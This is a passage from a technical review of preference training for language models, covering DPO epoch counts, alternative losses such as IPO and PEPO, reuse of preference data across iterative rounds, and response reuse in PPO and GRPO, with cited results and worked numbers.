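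The score on the task was 65.6% before DPO, 80.2% after one pass, 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three. Most of the gain came in the first pass, and the later gains may be partly noise, since the error margins on the paper's main results are about one point. Although the score showed no sign of decline, Castricato and colleagues released the one-pass models. The 13-billion-parameter version mentioned the forbidden topic in 15% of test conversations, compared with 34% before training and 13% for GPT-4. Its average on general benchmarks hardly changed (61.4 to 61.8).

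| Study | Data | $\beta$ | Passes | When outputs were best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Human comparisons of dialogues (HH) | 0.1 | 2 | Within a tenth of the first pass |
| Chen and colleagues | HH | Tuned | 1 for the win rate, 5 for margins | Part-way through the first pass |
| Barla and colleagues | UltraFeedback, scored by GPT-4 | 0.1 | Several | After a few passes |
| Tunstall and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | Up to 3 | After 3 passes |
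| Castricato and colleagues | Original and rewritten replies | 0.5 | 3 | After 3 passes, barely ahead of 1 |

Label consistency fits this ordering better than the number of passes does. HH records the judgments of many crowd workers, including their disagreements. In UltraFeedback, a single judge scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one is preferred. The Pink Elephant pairs are cleaner still, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the original reply mentioned the topic and the rewrite did not. Each pair teaches the same correct rule, so extra passes mostly reinforce it, as with the formula-labeled pairs on which Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for several passes. The test was also a yes-or-no question, on which GPT-4 agreed with two human annotators 98.5% and 94.5% of the time, so a model could gain little by writing longer answers. Model size and $\beta$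 also differ between the rows, so label quality is only a plausible explanation.

### Changing the loss

#### A larger β

Raising $\beta$ makes the push fade at a smaller gap without changing the form of the loss, as the table of pushes shows. Park and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 on HH and on a set of Reddit summaries. Models with a larger $\beta$ wrote shorter answers and stayed closer to the reference, but their answers were worse. When the researchers controlled length in a different way, runs with a small $\beta$ matched the answer lengths of the $\beta = 0.5$ runs and had win rates up to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on the summaries, even though they had drifted further from the reference. So distance from the reference isn't harmful in itself, and a larger $\beta$ restrains useful changes along with harmful ones.

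Chen and colleagues tried something similar by multiplying the reference model's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. With factors of 1.25 and above, win rate and ranking accuracy rose and fell together, as they did early in ordinary training. With lower factors, the two measures did not move together.

#### A finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one,

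$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(g - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that the developer chooses. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5. A pair with a gap of 3 gets pushed up, a pair with a gap of 8 gets pulled back, and a pair at 5 is left alone however many passes follow. This removes the endless growth of the margin, which is the part of the problem that repetition makes worst.

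IPO's target doesn't remove the rest of the problem. In the bag-of-words example, a target of 2.2 would stop training in the middle column, where the preferred answer has already fallen from 25% to 9%. Every pair also gets the same target, however clear the preference. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favors the rejected answer by more than the target, a model with an IPO loss of zero still ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues reported early declines with IPO as well as DPO. Barla and colleagues accept that such bounded losses sometimes work in practice, but point out that none comes with a guarantee.

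#### A correction for length

Park and colleagues subtract a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeat the derivation. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta g + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the share of people in the earlier formula.) With $\alpha = 0.01$, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than its rival starts with a margin of 1 for free, which cuts the initial push from 0.5 to 0.27 (times $\beta$). If it is 100 tokens shorter, the push rises to 0.73. The pairs that could teach the model to ramble count for less, and those that show a short answer winning count for more.

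In the two-pass run on HH, the length-corrected model's win rate improved steadily throughout instead of peaking in the first tenth. At the end of the second pass it beat the ordinary DPO model, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers little more than half as long. This is the best evidence that the early peak doesn't mean the data has run out, since the model kept learning from the same pairs through a second pass once it could no longer score by writing more.

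The correction had less effect when the researchers compared final models at the same $\beta$. The win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on the summaries, and neither change was statistically significant with 256 test answers. Since the GPT-4 judge favors long answers, keeping the win rate about the same with much shorter ones may still be a real improvement. But the correction requires a developer to know which feature the model is exploiting and to write it as a formula, which is easy for length but would be much harder for flattery or a confident tone.

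#### A target from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, but use it only to set targets. They first train it on the pairs, then train the language model to minimize

$$\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \beta g\big)^2.$$

Each pair now has its own finite target. If the reward model scores the two answers 1 point apart and $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap should settle at 10. If it scores them equally, the gap should stay at zero, whichever answer was labeled as preferred. This works like the soft labels in Cohere's reward models.

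They also trained against a family of reward models, to allow for errors in any one of them, and reported that the resulting language models were more robust when the preference annotations shifted. Barla and colleagues count this among the methods that have reduced over-optimization in experiments. Its weakness is that a reward model that has memorized its labels would reproduce them as targets, so the number of passes still matters when training the reward model.

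#### Disagreement between several models

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, assumes that errors from fitting a finite dataset will differ between models trained on different parts of it. They split the pairs into $L$ equal parts and train a separate set of LoRA weights (an adapter) on each. Their only change to the training loss is to add a constant of 0.1 to the margin, which slightly reduces the gap needed to fit a pair. They found that the constant's exact value made no substantial difference.

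Most of PEPO's change occurs during text generation. For each next token, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any member gives it, then rescales these minimums to add up to one. If two members give three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the minimums are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The first member's favorite token loses its lead because the second member gives it a probability of only 0.2. A quirk that one adapter learned from its own pairs therefore can't dominate the output.

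With three members for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, the win rate rose and then stayed level, whereas ordinary DPO's had dropped. Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member trained on less data. Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with $\chi^2$PO, which uses a stricter penalty for leaving the reference, and with DPO plus an ordinary supervised loss, taking each method at its best pass.

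| Starting model | PEPO | $\chi^2$PO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is probably real, although all runs used one random seed.

The comparison across passes has a flaw that the paper doesn't discuss. Every run used batches of 64, so each PEPO adapter, which trains on a third of the pairs, makes a third as many updates per pass as ordinary DPO. After six passes it has made as many updates as ordinary DPO makes in two. Some of PEPO's stability might therefore come from training each adapter less. Training a single adapter on a third of the data for the same number of passes would separate this effect from the effect of using several adapters.

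The paper also proves that PEPO needs good coverage only of the kinds of responses a good model would give, whereas the guarantees for DPO require data that covers every response a model might give. The proof applies to a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, so it supports the idea behind PEPO more than its implementation. PEPO doesn't produce a single set of weights. It combines the ensemble members at every token, so each member must be run for every token generated. The paper describes PEPO as suitable only for the last step in training.

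### Does early stopping solve the problem?

Barla and colleagues reject the simple remedy of stopping training at the peak when DPO's win rate rises and then falls. They argue that "it is impossible to monitor the generation quality" during training, and that selecting a checkpoint by validation loss, which a developer can monitor, gives the wrong one.

They give good evidence that validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. In their runs, higher validation losses went with better win rates. Chen and colleagues found the opposite problem within the first pass on HH, where the loss kept falling after the win rate had started to drop. Stopping at the lowest loss would have been too early in the first case and too late in the second, so no fixed correction would work for both.

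Their own experiments contradict the claim about monitoring quality. They measured the win rate for every method after every pass, using a judge model run on their own machines. For an 8-billion-parameter model, writing and judging the 805 answers took about 30 minutes on one recent GPU, while one pass of ordinary DPO took 3.61 hours. Checking quality once per pass therefore adds about 14% to the computing time, less than many developers spend on trying out learning rates. The comparison with other remedies also relies on these checks, since picking each method's best pass by win rate is early stopping.

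The limits of early stopping are harder to see from their paper. Checking once per pass would miss the peak that Park and colleagues found a tenth of the way through the first pass. Ten checks per pass on all 805 prompts would take about 5 hours, longer than the training. Using 256 prompts, as Park's group did, would cut that to about an hour and a half, but the standard error of each win rate would then be about 3 points, so small differences between neighboring checkpoints could not be distinguished from noise. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overestimate that checkpoint's true win rate, so the developer needs a second set of prompts to measure it.

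The choice of judge matters more than the training schedule. On HH, stopping when GPT-4's win rate peaked would have selected a model that had doubled the length of its answers and learned little else. The length-corrected run shows how much improvement was still to come. Early stopping limits the damage from a flawed loss, but it can't recover what the model would have learned from the same pairs with a better one.

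## Should preference data from earlier rounds be kept or discarded?

Early stopping and better losses make better use of a fixed set of pairs, but they don't add comparisons of the answers that the model has started to write. Park and colleagues' DPO model went wrong on a kind of long answer that its training pairs hardly covered. A developer can fill such a gap by sampling answers from the trained model, asking people or a reward model to compare them, and training again. Each such cycle is a round. From the second round on, the developer has both old and new comparisons, and keeping or discarding the old ones determines how many times the model trains on them.

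### One round and its choices

In each round, the current model writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and people, a reward model or an answer-checking program decide which are better. The developer trains the model on the resulting pairs, and the trained model writes the responses for the next round.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published an automated version of this procedure for an 8-billion-parameter model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They scored the responses with a reward model they had trained for one pass over public comparisons, paired the best response to each prompt with the worst, and ran DPO on the pairs.

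Before training, the developer has to choose which earlier pairs to add (all of them, those from the last few rounds, or none) and whether to continue from the latest model or restart from the SFT model. Suppose there are five rounds of equal size, and in each round the developer makes one pass over the pairs in use. In the last column of the table, 1 means one pass over one round's pairs.

| Pairs in use | Each round starts from | Times the final model has trained on the pairs from rounds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Total training |
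|---|---|---|---|
| All so far | Latest model | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 15 |
| All so far | SFT model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15 |
| Last two rounds | Latest model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 9 |
| Last two rounds | SFT model | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 9 |
| Newest only | Latest model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Newest only | SFT model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5 |

If a developer keeps all the pairs and continues from the latest model each round, the final model has made five passes over the oldest pairs, even though every round used "one epoch". With two passes per round, it would have made ten. Restarting with all the pairs and continuing with only the newest ones both give the final model one pass over every pair. Restarting takes three times as much computation here, but it mixes old and new pairs, whereas a model that continues on the newest pairs trains on the oldest ones first and may forget them.

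### The reference model

In DPO, the developer also has to choose the reference model, which can remain the SFT model throughout or change to the latest model at the start of each round. If every round fits the same reward $r$ perfectly, the exact solution from the derivation of DPO applies again each time the reference moves. After $T$ rounds, the model is

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

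Five rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ therefore move the model as far as a single round with $\beta = 0.1$. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) similarly liken using a moving reference to maximizing the reward with no penalty for drifting. They keep the SFT model as the reference to preserve the penalty.

Moving the reference also renews DPO's push on old pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push on a pair falls to about a tenth of its initial strength when the gap reaches 30. If the latest model then becomes the reference, the gap returns to zero and the push returns to its initial strength. A developer who kept every pair and also moved the reference would therefore restart training on the oldest pairs in every round. The methods below avoid this combination.

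| Method | Pairs in use | Each round starts from | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | All so far | SFT model | SFT model |
| Dong and colleagues | All so far, by their description | Latest model | SFT model |
| *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* | Newest only | Latest model | Latest model |
| *AIPO* | Newest only | Latest model | Latest model |

### Reward models that accumulate comparisons

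A reward model doesn't write responses, so it can still learn what people prefer from comparisons of old responses. Reward models often get worse on a second pass over the same data, so it makes sense to retrain them each round from the same starting point on everything collected so far. That way, old comparisons don't get more passes than new ones.

Large developers have tended to keep their early data. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic (Bai et al., 2022) and Meta (Llama 2) typically gave crowdworkers a new model about once a week to collect new comparisons. Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout while collecting about 1.4 million new ones, so more than half of its pairs at the end still predated the project. We can't tell from this how Llama 2 would have turned out without the old pairs.

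*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from developing the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers developed 15 versions by repeating a cycle of collecting data, training reward models and training the chat model. They tested the first seven before the public launch and deployed the other eight to users. Annotators compared pairs of responses, and the researchers periodically trained a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. They tested each reward model separately on each batch of comparisons. The table gives accuracy on comparisons that annotators made by reading finished conversations.

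| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The figures above the diagonal are accuracies on batches that the reward model had not trained on, and they are not much better than chance. When annotators chatted with a character themselves and compared responses turn by turn, these accuracies were between 50.0% and 54.6%. People's tastes are unlikely to change that quickly. The conversations and the chat models that produced the responses probably changed, and the reward models didn't generalize to them. Whatever the cause, a developer in this position can't rely on last month's comparisons alone.

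The figures below the diagonal show no sign of forgetting. Accuracy on the September batch rose from 72.5% at first to 74.2% three batches later. Nie and colleagues conclude that preference data can accumulate without conflicts, which they attribute to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly the same throughout.

The experiment doesn't show that the old batches were worth keeping, because it didn't include a reward model trained on the newest batch alone. If a model trained only on December's comparisons also scored 74% on them, the earlier three batches would have contributed nothing to the current task. The table gives some reason to suspect that their contribution was small. Models trained on earlier data predicted later batches poorly, and adding later data barely improved accuracy on earlier batches, which suggests that each batch contained different information. But the old batches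 would still be useful if users kept having the older kinds of conversation.

Nie and colleagues accumulate comparisons for the reward model, but they rebuild one of the chat model's main fine-tuning sets for each new version. They sample responses to recent user conversations and keep the ones that the reward model scores highest. They want the training text to resemble what the model will write in use.

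### Training the language model on the whole history

The theoretical case for keeping everything comes from Xiong and colleagues. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with unknown weights. Each labeled pair provides information about the weights in the direction $z$, the difference between the two responses' features. After pairs $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the remaining uncertainty about a new comparison $z$ is proportional to

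$$\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Every additional pair makes $\Sigma$ larger or leaves it unchanged in any given direction, so old data can never increase the uncertainty. With a single feature, $\lambda = 1$ and 100 past pairs that each differ by 1, the uncertainty about another such pair is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10. If the developer discards 75 of those pairs, it nearly doubles, to 0.20.

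Their algorithm therefore finds the best model for all the data so far, samples new responses where uncertainty is greatest, and adds the new comparisons to that data. They prove that it gets close to the best possible model after a limited number of rounds. The proof assumes that one unchanging reward generates every label and that each round finds the exact optimum for its data. These assumptions rule out changing guidelines and overfitting from repeated passes, so the proof supports the value of coverage but doesn't show how many passes are safe.

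Xiong and colleagues also ran an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human labelers. One group of runs used DPO on 77,000 comparisons collected in advance. The other started with 25,000 of these and gathered 52,000 more over three rounds from the model as it improved, so both used the same number of labels. UltraRM-13B was also used to measure quality. The iterative model scored 2.67, compared with 2.15 for ordinary DPO, and UltraRM-13B scored its answers higher 67% of the time. On a small test of 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the iterative model in 42 comparisons and ordinary DPO in 13, with the rest tied.

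The comparison was fair to ordinary DPO, since Xiong and colleagues picked its best checkpoint by the reward model's score. That checkpoint could come after two or three passes, later than the one with the lowest validation loss. The result shows that fresh comparisons are more useful than the same number of old ones. Both groups kept everything they collected, though, so the experiment doesn't test whether the iterative model would have done as well after discarding its first 25,000 comparisons.

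#### What "two epochs on the history" meant

Dong and colleagues applied the theory to a larger model, running DPO for two epochs on the historical data in each round. To save time, they continued from the latest model instead of restarting. They report that this halved training time with no loss of performance, but they don't give figures for the comparison.

If Dong and colleagues made two passes over all the pairs in each of three rounds, the final model trained six times on the first round's pairs, four times on the second's and twice on the third's. But continuing wouldn't then save any time by itself, because two passes over the same pairs take equally long whichever model they start from. Dong and colleagues also write that their training data was the same as in the restarting versions but in a different order. The time saving and the different order would both make sense if the continued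 model trained only on each round's new pairs. Three rounds would then take 3 units of training, exactly half of the 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 needed to restart on everything each round, and the final model would have trained on every pair twice. It's worth checking the code before copying the recipe, because the two readings differ by a factor of three in how often the model trains on the oldest pairs.

On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, the finished model won 31.3% of comparisons, against 22.5% for Dong and colleagues' one-off DPO run and 10.2% for the SFT model. They could raise the score to 44.8%, but they warn against doing so because scores on academic benchmarks then dropped significantly. They link such inflated results to more epochs and to the choice of starting checkpoint.

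### Training only on the newest pairs

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, discarded each round's pairs before starting the next. They used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. In each round the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, up to 10 pairs per problem, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The loss was DPO plus an ordinary supervised loss on the correct solutions. Each round lasted at most 5,000 updates on batches of 16, or about 1.4 passes.

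Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after successive rounds. The gains shrank quickly, which Pang and colleagues attribute partly to reusing the same problems in every round. To check whether the extra rounds helped only by adding more training pairs, they ran a single round with 20 pairs per problem. It reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two ordinary rounds.

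This supports using fresh responses rather than more pairs from the old model, but the two-round model had other advantages. Its reference model was updated between rounds, so the DPO penalty let it move further from its starting point. The extra pairs in the single round may also have reused some of the same solutions, because the researchers doubled the number of pairs per problem and did not mention sampling more solutions. Reusing responses across pairs made OpenAI's reward model overfit within one pass.

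The method didn't discard everything. Pang and colleagues always included the human-written solution among the correct ones so that every problem had at least one, which meant the same text could come back in each round. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) reuses much more data. It always uses a human-written answer as the preferred response and the latest model's answer as the rejected one, so only the rejected response changes between rounds. Pang and colleagues point out that SPIN stops helping once the model writes as well as the humans did.

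Discarding earlier pairs loses a larger share of the data as a model makes fewer mistakes. When Pang and colleagues ran the same procedure on multiple-choice science questions, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. For more and more questions, all of the model's answers were right, so there was no wrong answer to pair with a right one. By the third round, the older pairs outnumbered the new ones by six to one. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 86.2% to 86.7%. Pang and colleagues suggest that adding the earlier pairs might have improved performance further, but left that to future work.

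#### Many small rounds

If old pairs lose value as the model changes, refreshing them more often should help. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AIPO* by fixing the total number of pairs and varying the number of rounds. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, wrote both the prompts and the responses, and a small reward model ranked the responses. In each round, they made one pass over the new pairs and then updated the reference model.

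Training over more rounds with fewer pairs in each was more stable and reached a higher peak score. Reducing the round size further eventually brought only marginal gains, and Shen and colleagues settled on 20,000 pairs per round, about 78 updates at their batch size. The model's answers also grew longer from round to round, a stronger version of the drift that Park and colleagues saw in ordinary DPO. Shen and colleagues think the fresh responses and the updated reference both contribute to the improvement, but every additional round supplied both, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

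### Why old pairs lose value

A preference pair from an early round compares two responses that the current model may no longer write. Xiong and colleagues report that in Anthropic's experiments, the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point could exceed 25. At a divergence of 25, a typical response from the trained model is about 70 billion times as likely under that model as under the starting model. Over 200 tokens, this is a change of only about 13% per token, but it makes whole responses from the starting model quite different from the trained model's.

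Shen and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave each token of its own preferred responses a typical probability of 76%, compared with 32% for preferred responses written by other language models and 15% for rejected ones. Training on the model's own responses instead, ranked by the same reward model, raised its win rate on a set of hard user questions from 13.6% to 17.6%. Responses from an earlier round are closer to what the current model would write than responses from another model, so keeping them presumably does less harm.

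Pairs of the model's own responses are also harder for a reward model to rank correctly because the two responses are more alike, with an average similarity score of 0.86 compared with 0.64 for the other models' responses. Shen and colleagues suspect that forcing the model to separate near-identical answers is one reason its answers get longer and less informative. Old pairs may show clearer differences, which is a reason to keep some of them.

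Labels can go out of date as well as responses. Meta's researchers linked a fall in user engagement to heavy emoji use by one version of its chat characters, and they changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of data for later versions. Comparisons collected before such a change may still favor emojis, and a reward model trained on both sets would get contradictory labels. In self-rewarding methods, the language model judges its own responses, so the judge changes every round and kept labels come from a weaker version of the model. Dong and colleagues didn't have this problem, because a single fixed reward model labeled the responses in every round.

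If the old labels are bad but the responses are still useful, a developer can relabel the pairs with a current reward model, as Cohere did with its 4 million lower-quality comparisons. If people labeled the pairs and the guidelines haven't changed, discarding them wastes money. Pairs that a model generated and labeled take only computing time to replace in the next round.

None of these experiments compares training with and without the earlier pairs while holding everything else fixed. That would take two runs from the same checkpoint, with the same reference model and the same number of updates, one on the newest pairs and the other on a mixture of all rounds. Limiting how often the second run repeats its oldest pairs would also help, because otherwise extra passes alone could explain a bad result.

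### Keeping the judgments without the responses

Xiong and colleagues tested a method that uses the 77,000 old comparisons only to train a reward model. They sampled new responses from the language model in several stages, labeled them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the results. The method needed no new labels from UltraRM-13B, which stood in for human labelers. It scored 2.59, compared with 2.15 for DPO directly on the old comparisons and 2.67 for the iterative method, which collected 52,000 new labels. Fresh responses labeled by the reward model therefore gave most of the benefit of the iterative method. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reward model generalizes better than a language model trained on the same pairs.

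The result depends on how well the reward model judges responses it hasn't trained on. In this experiment, one model had produced all the labels by an unchanging standard, which another model can learn to imitate fairly easily. Meta's annotators were harder to predict. A reward model trained on all their comparisons up to October agreed with 55.5% of those on finished conversations in the December batch. Labels of that quality would have taught the chat model very little about what people wanted by December.

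## Why can reinforcement learning return to the same prompts?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses each time it returns to a prompt, so it doesn't train on the same text again. Training repeatedly on the same responses is riskier, because they no longer come from the current model once it has been updated.

### Several steps on the same responses

Developers reuse responses to save time. When Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained five models on mathematics problems for *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, sampling took between 37% and 67% of the total time in their standard runs. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, allows several gradient steps per batch of responses. For each token $y_t$ in a response to prompt $x$, it compares the model in training with the older copy that wrote the response:

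$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It then maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the response did than expected, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. The ratio corrects for the response's age, so a token that the current model is half as likely to write counts half as much. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. If a token had a probability of 0.50 when the old model wrote it and the response did well, the updates raise the probability to 0.60, where the ratio reaches 1.2 and the gradient for that token disappears. If the response did badly, the push stops at 0.40.

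On the first step the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often take only one step per batch and so never use clipping, PPO's main safeguard. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that even in ordinary PPO runs on human-preference rewards, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off did no harm.

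Each further step makes the batch less useful. The advantages still compare the responses with what the old model could do, although the current model may be better. The ratio corrects each token separately and doesn't account for whether the current model would have reached that point in the text. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% less likely, each ratio is 0.99, well inside the clipping range, but the whole response is about 23,000 times less likely. Training on its last paragraph then teaches the model how to continue a text that it would almost never write.

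In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by training on 7,500 mathematics problems with GRPO, a variant of PPO explained below. They made 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch of responses before sampling the next. The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark. The last column shows results when clipping is replaced with a penalty that grows with the square of $r_t - 1$.

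| Model | Before | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes | 16 passes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 50.6% | 55.8% | 12.0% | 7.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 64.2% | 64.8% | 46.2% | 22.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 73.0% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 0.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 52.8% | 58.0% | 54.4% | 37.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 64.5% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 45.0% | 8.0% | 55.8% |
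| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.6% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 8.0% | 75.8% |

With 500 test problems, the standard error is about two points, so the differences between two and four passes are mostly noise. By eight passes the smaller models have collapsed, and by 16 all of them have. The penalty helps because it pulls a token's probability back when it has moved too far. Clipping only stops pushing it, so updates to other tokens can still carry it further.

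None of these runs used a single pass, and the extra passes presumably added optimizer steps too. A second set of runs on the 3-billion-parameter model better separates the effect of reusing responses from that of taking more steps. Splitting each batch into eight parts and taking one step on each didn't cause a collapse by itself, but taking eight steps on the same full batch made training unstable. Both schedules take eight steps between samplings, so repeating the responses seems to do more harm than the batch becoming outdated as the model changes.

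Training on responses sampled from an older version of the model does some harm even without reuse. Tian and colleagues sampled enough responses for 1,024 updates at a time and trained on each response once. Compared with sampling every four updates, this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4 to 9 points, depending on the model. They recovered most or all of the loss by widening the clipping range and dropping any low-scoring response once one of its tokens had become 10,000 times less likely. They report each run's best checkpoint, so a late collapse wouldn't show in these scores.

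Li, Li and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Unlocking the Critic*, they reviewed 74 of their own runs on mathematical reasoning and counted a run as failed if the entropy of the model's predictions collapsed or rose without settling. Of the 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs with one update per batch. But the runs also differed in starting model, reward and batch size, and the count doesn't separate runs that reused the same responses from runs that split each batch into parts.

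Some developers do better with a few passes. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a replication of an OpenAI summarization project, used four passes per batch without trouble. Its summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so even if every token became 1% less likely, a summary would still be at least 59% as likely as before. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) got its best GRPO result with three passes instead of one, although three passes hastened the collapse when the reward came from the model's own confidence or entropy. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (Motif Technologies, 2025) also found several steps per batch more stable than the standard procedure, but gives no figures. Up to about four passes seem tolerable in many settings, though the benefit over one pass is uncertain.

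### When a prompt stops teaching

PPO usually needs a second network to estimate how well a response should do. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares responses with each other instead. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and response $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token in the response shares this advantage, and the rest of the objective is PPO's. Suppose a program checks the answers and gives 1 for a right one and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The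 same happens if all eight are wrong.

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt, all eight responses agree with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

| Success rate | All 8 responses agree | All 16 responses agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.8 (or 0.2) | 17% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 (or 0.1) | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 (or 0.05) | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 92% | 85% |

This limits overfitting in a way that the other kinds of training don't. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO keep updating the model on an example after the model has fitted it. With GRPO and checked answers, the updates mostly disappear once the model reliably solves the problem, so returning to an easy prompt wastes computation but changes the model little.

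A hard prompt can be more useful on a later pass than on the first, because the model may have improved in the meantime. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time and makes eight attempts per visit, all eight fail on 85% of visits, so those visits produce no signal. If training on other problems raises its success rate to 20%, only 17% of visits produce no signal.

The limit applies only when rewards can tie. A learned reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences. In a group of two, scores of 2.01 and 1.99 give the same advantages as scores of 5 and −5. The model can therefore keep training on the same prompt indefinitely, whether or not the score differences reflect differences in quality.

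### How many prompts and how many passes

Recent prompt sets for reinforcement learning mostly contain tens of thousands of prompts, up to about 105,000 for Olmo 3. Readers often have to calculate the number of passes from the training settings. Li and colleagues, for example, trained for 500 steps with 64 prompts per step and 300 steps with 128, a total of 70,400 visits to the roughly 17,000 DAPO prompts, or about four passes.

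| Run | Reward | Prompts | Passes over the prompts | Passes over each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reward model | 31,000 | About 8 | 1 |
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | Reward model | 116,722 | 8.6 | 4 |
| Li and colleagues, first 800 steps | Checked answers | 17,000 | About 4 | 1 |
| Tian and colleagues | Checked answers | 40,000 | About 3 | 1 |

These pass counts are similar to those in supervised fine-tuning, but here only the prompts repeat. In Li and colleagues' run, four passes produced about 32 different responses to each prompt, and the model trained on each response once. Some experiments use far fewer prompts, even a single one, and repeat them many more times.

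### Choosing which prompts to keep

A group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives no training signal, so developers try to remove the prompts that would produce one. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) measured groups of eight answers at the start of reinforcement learning on three text-classification tasks. On contracts, 75.8% of groups were all right and 5.3% all wrong, so only 18.8% gave any signal. The training mix seems to contain about 30% hard prompts, compared with 11% in the original data, which by simple arithmetic raises the share of groups that give a signal to about 25%. On another task, based on peer reviews, accuracy on hard prompts rose from about 8% to 23% during training, while accuracy on easy ones stayed at about 93%.

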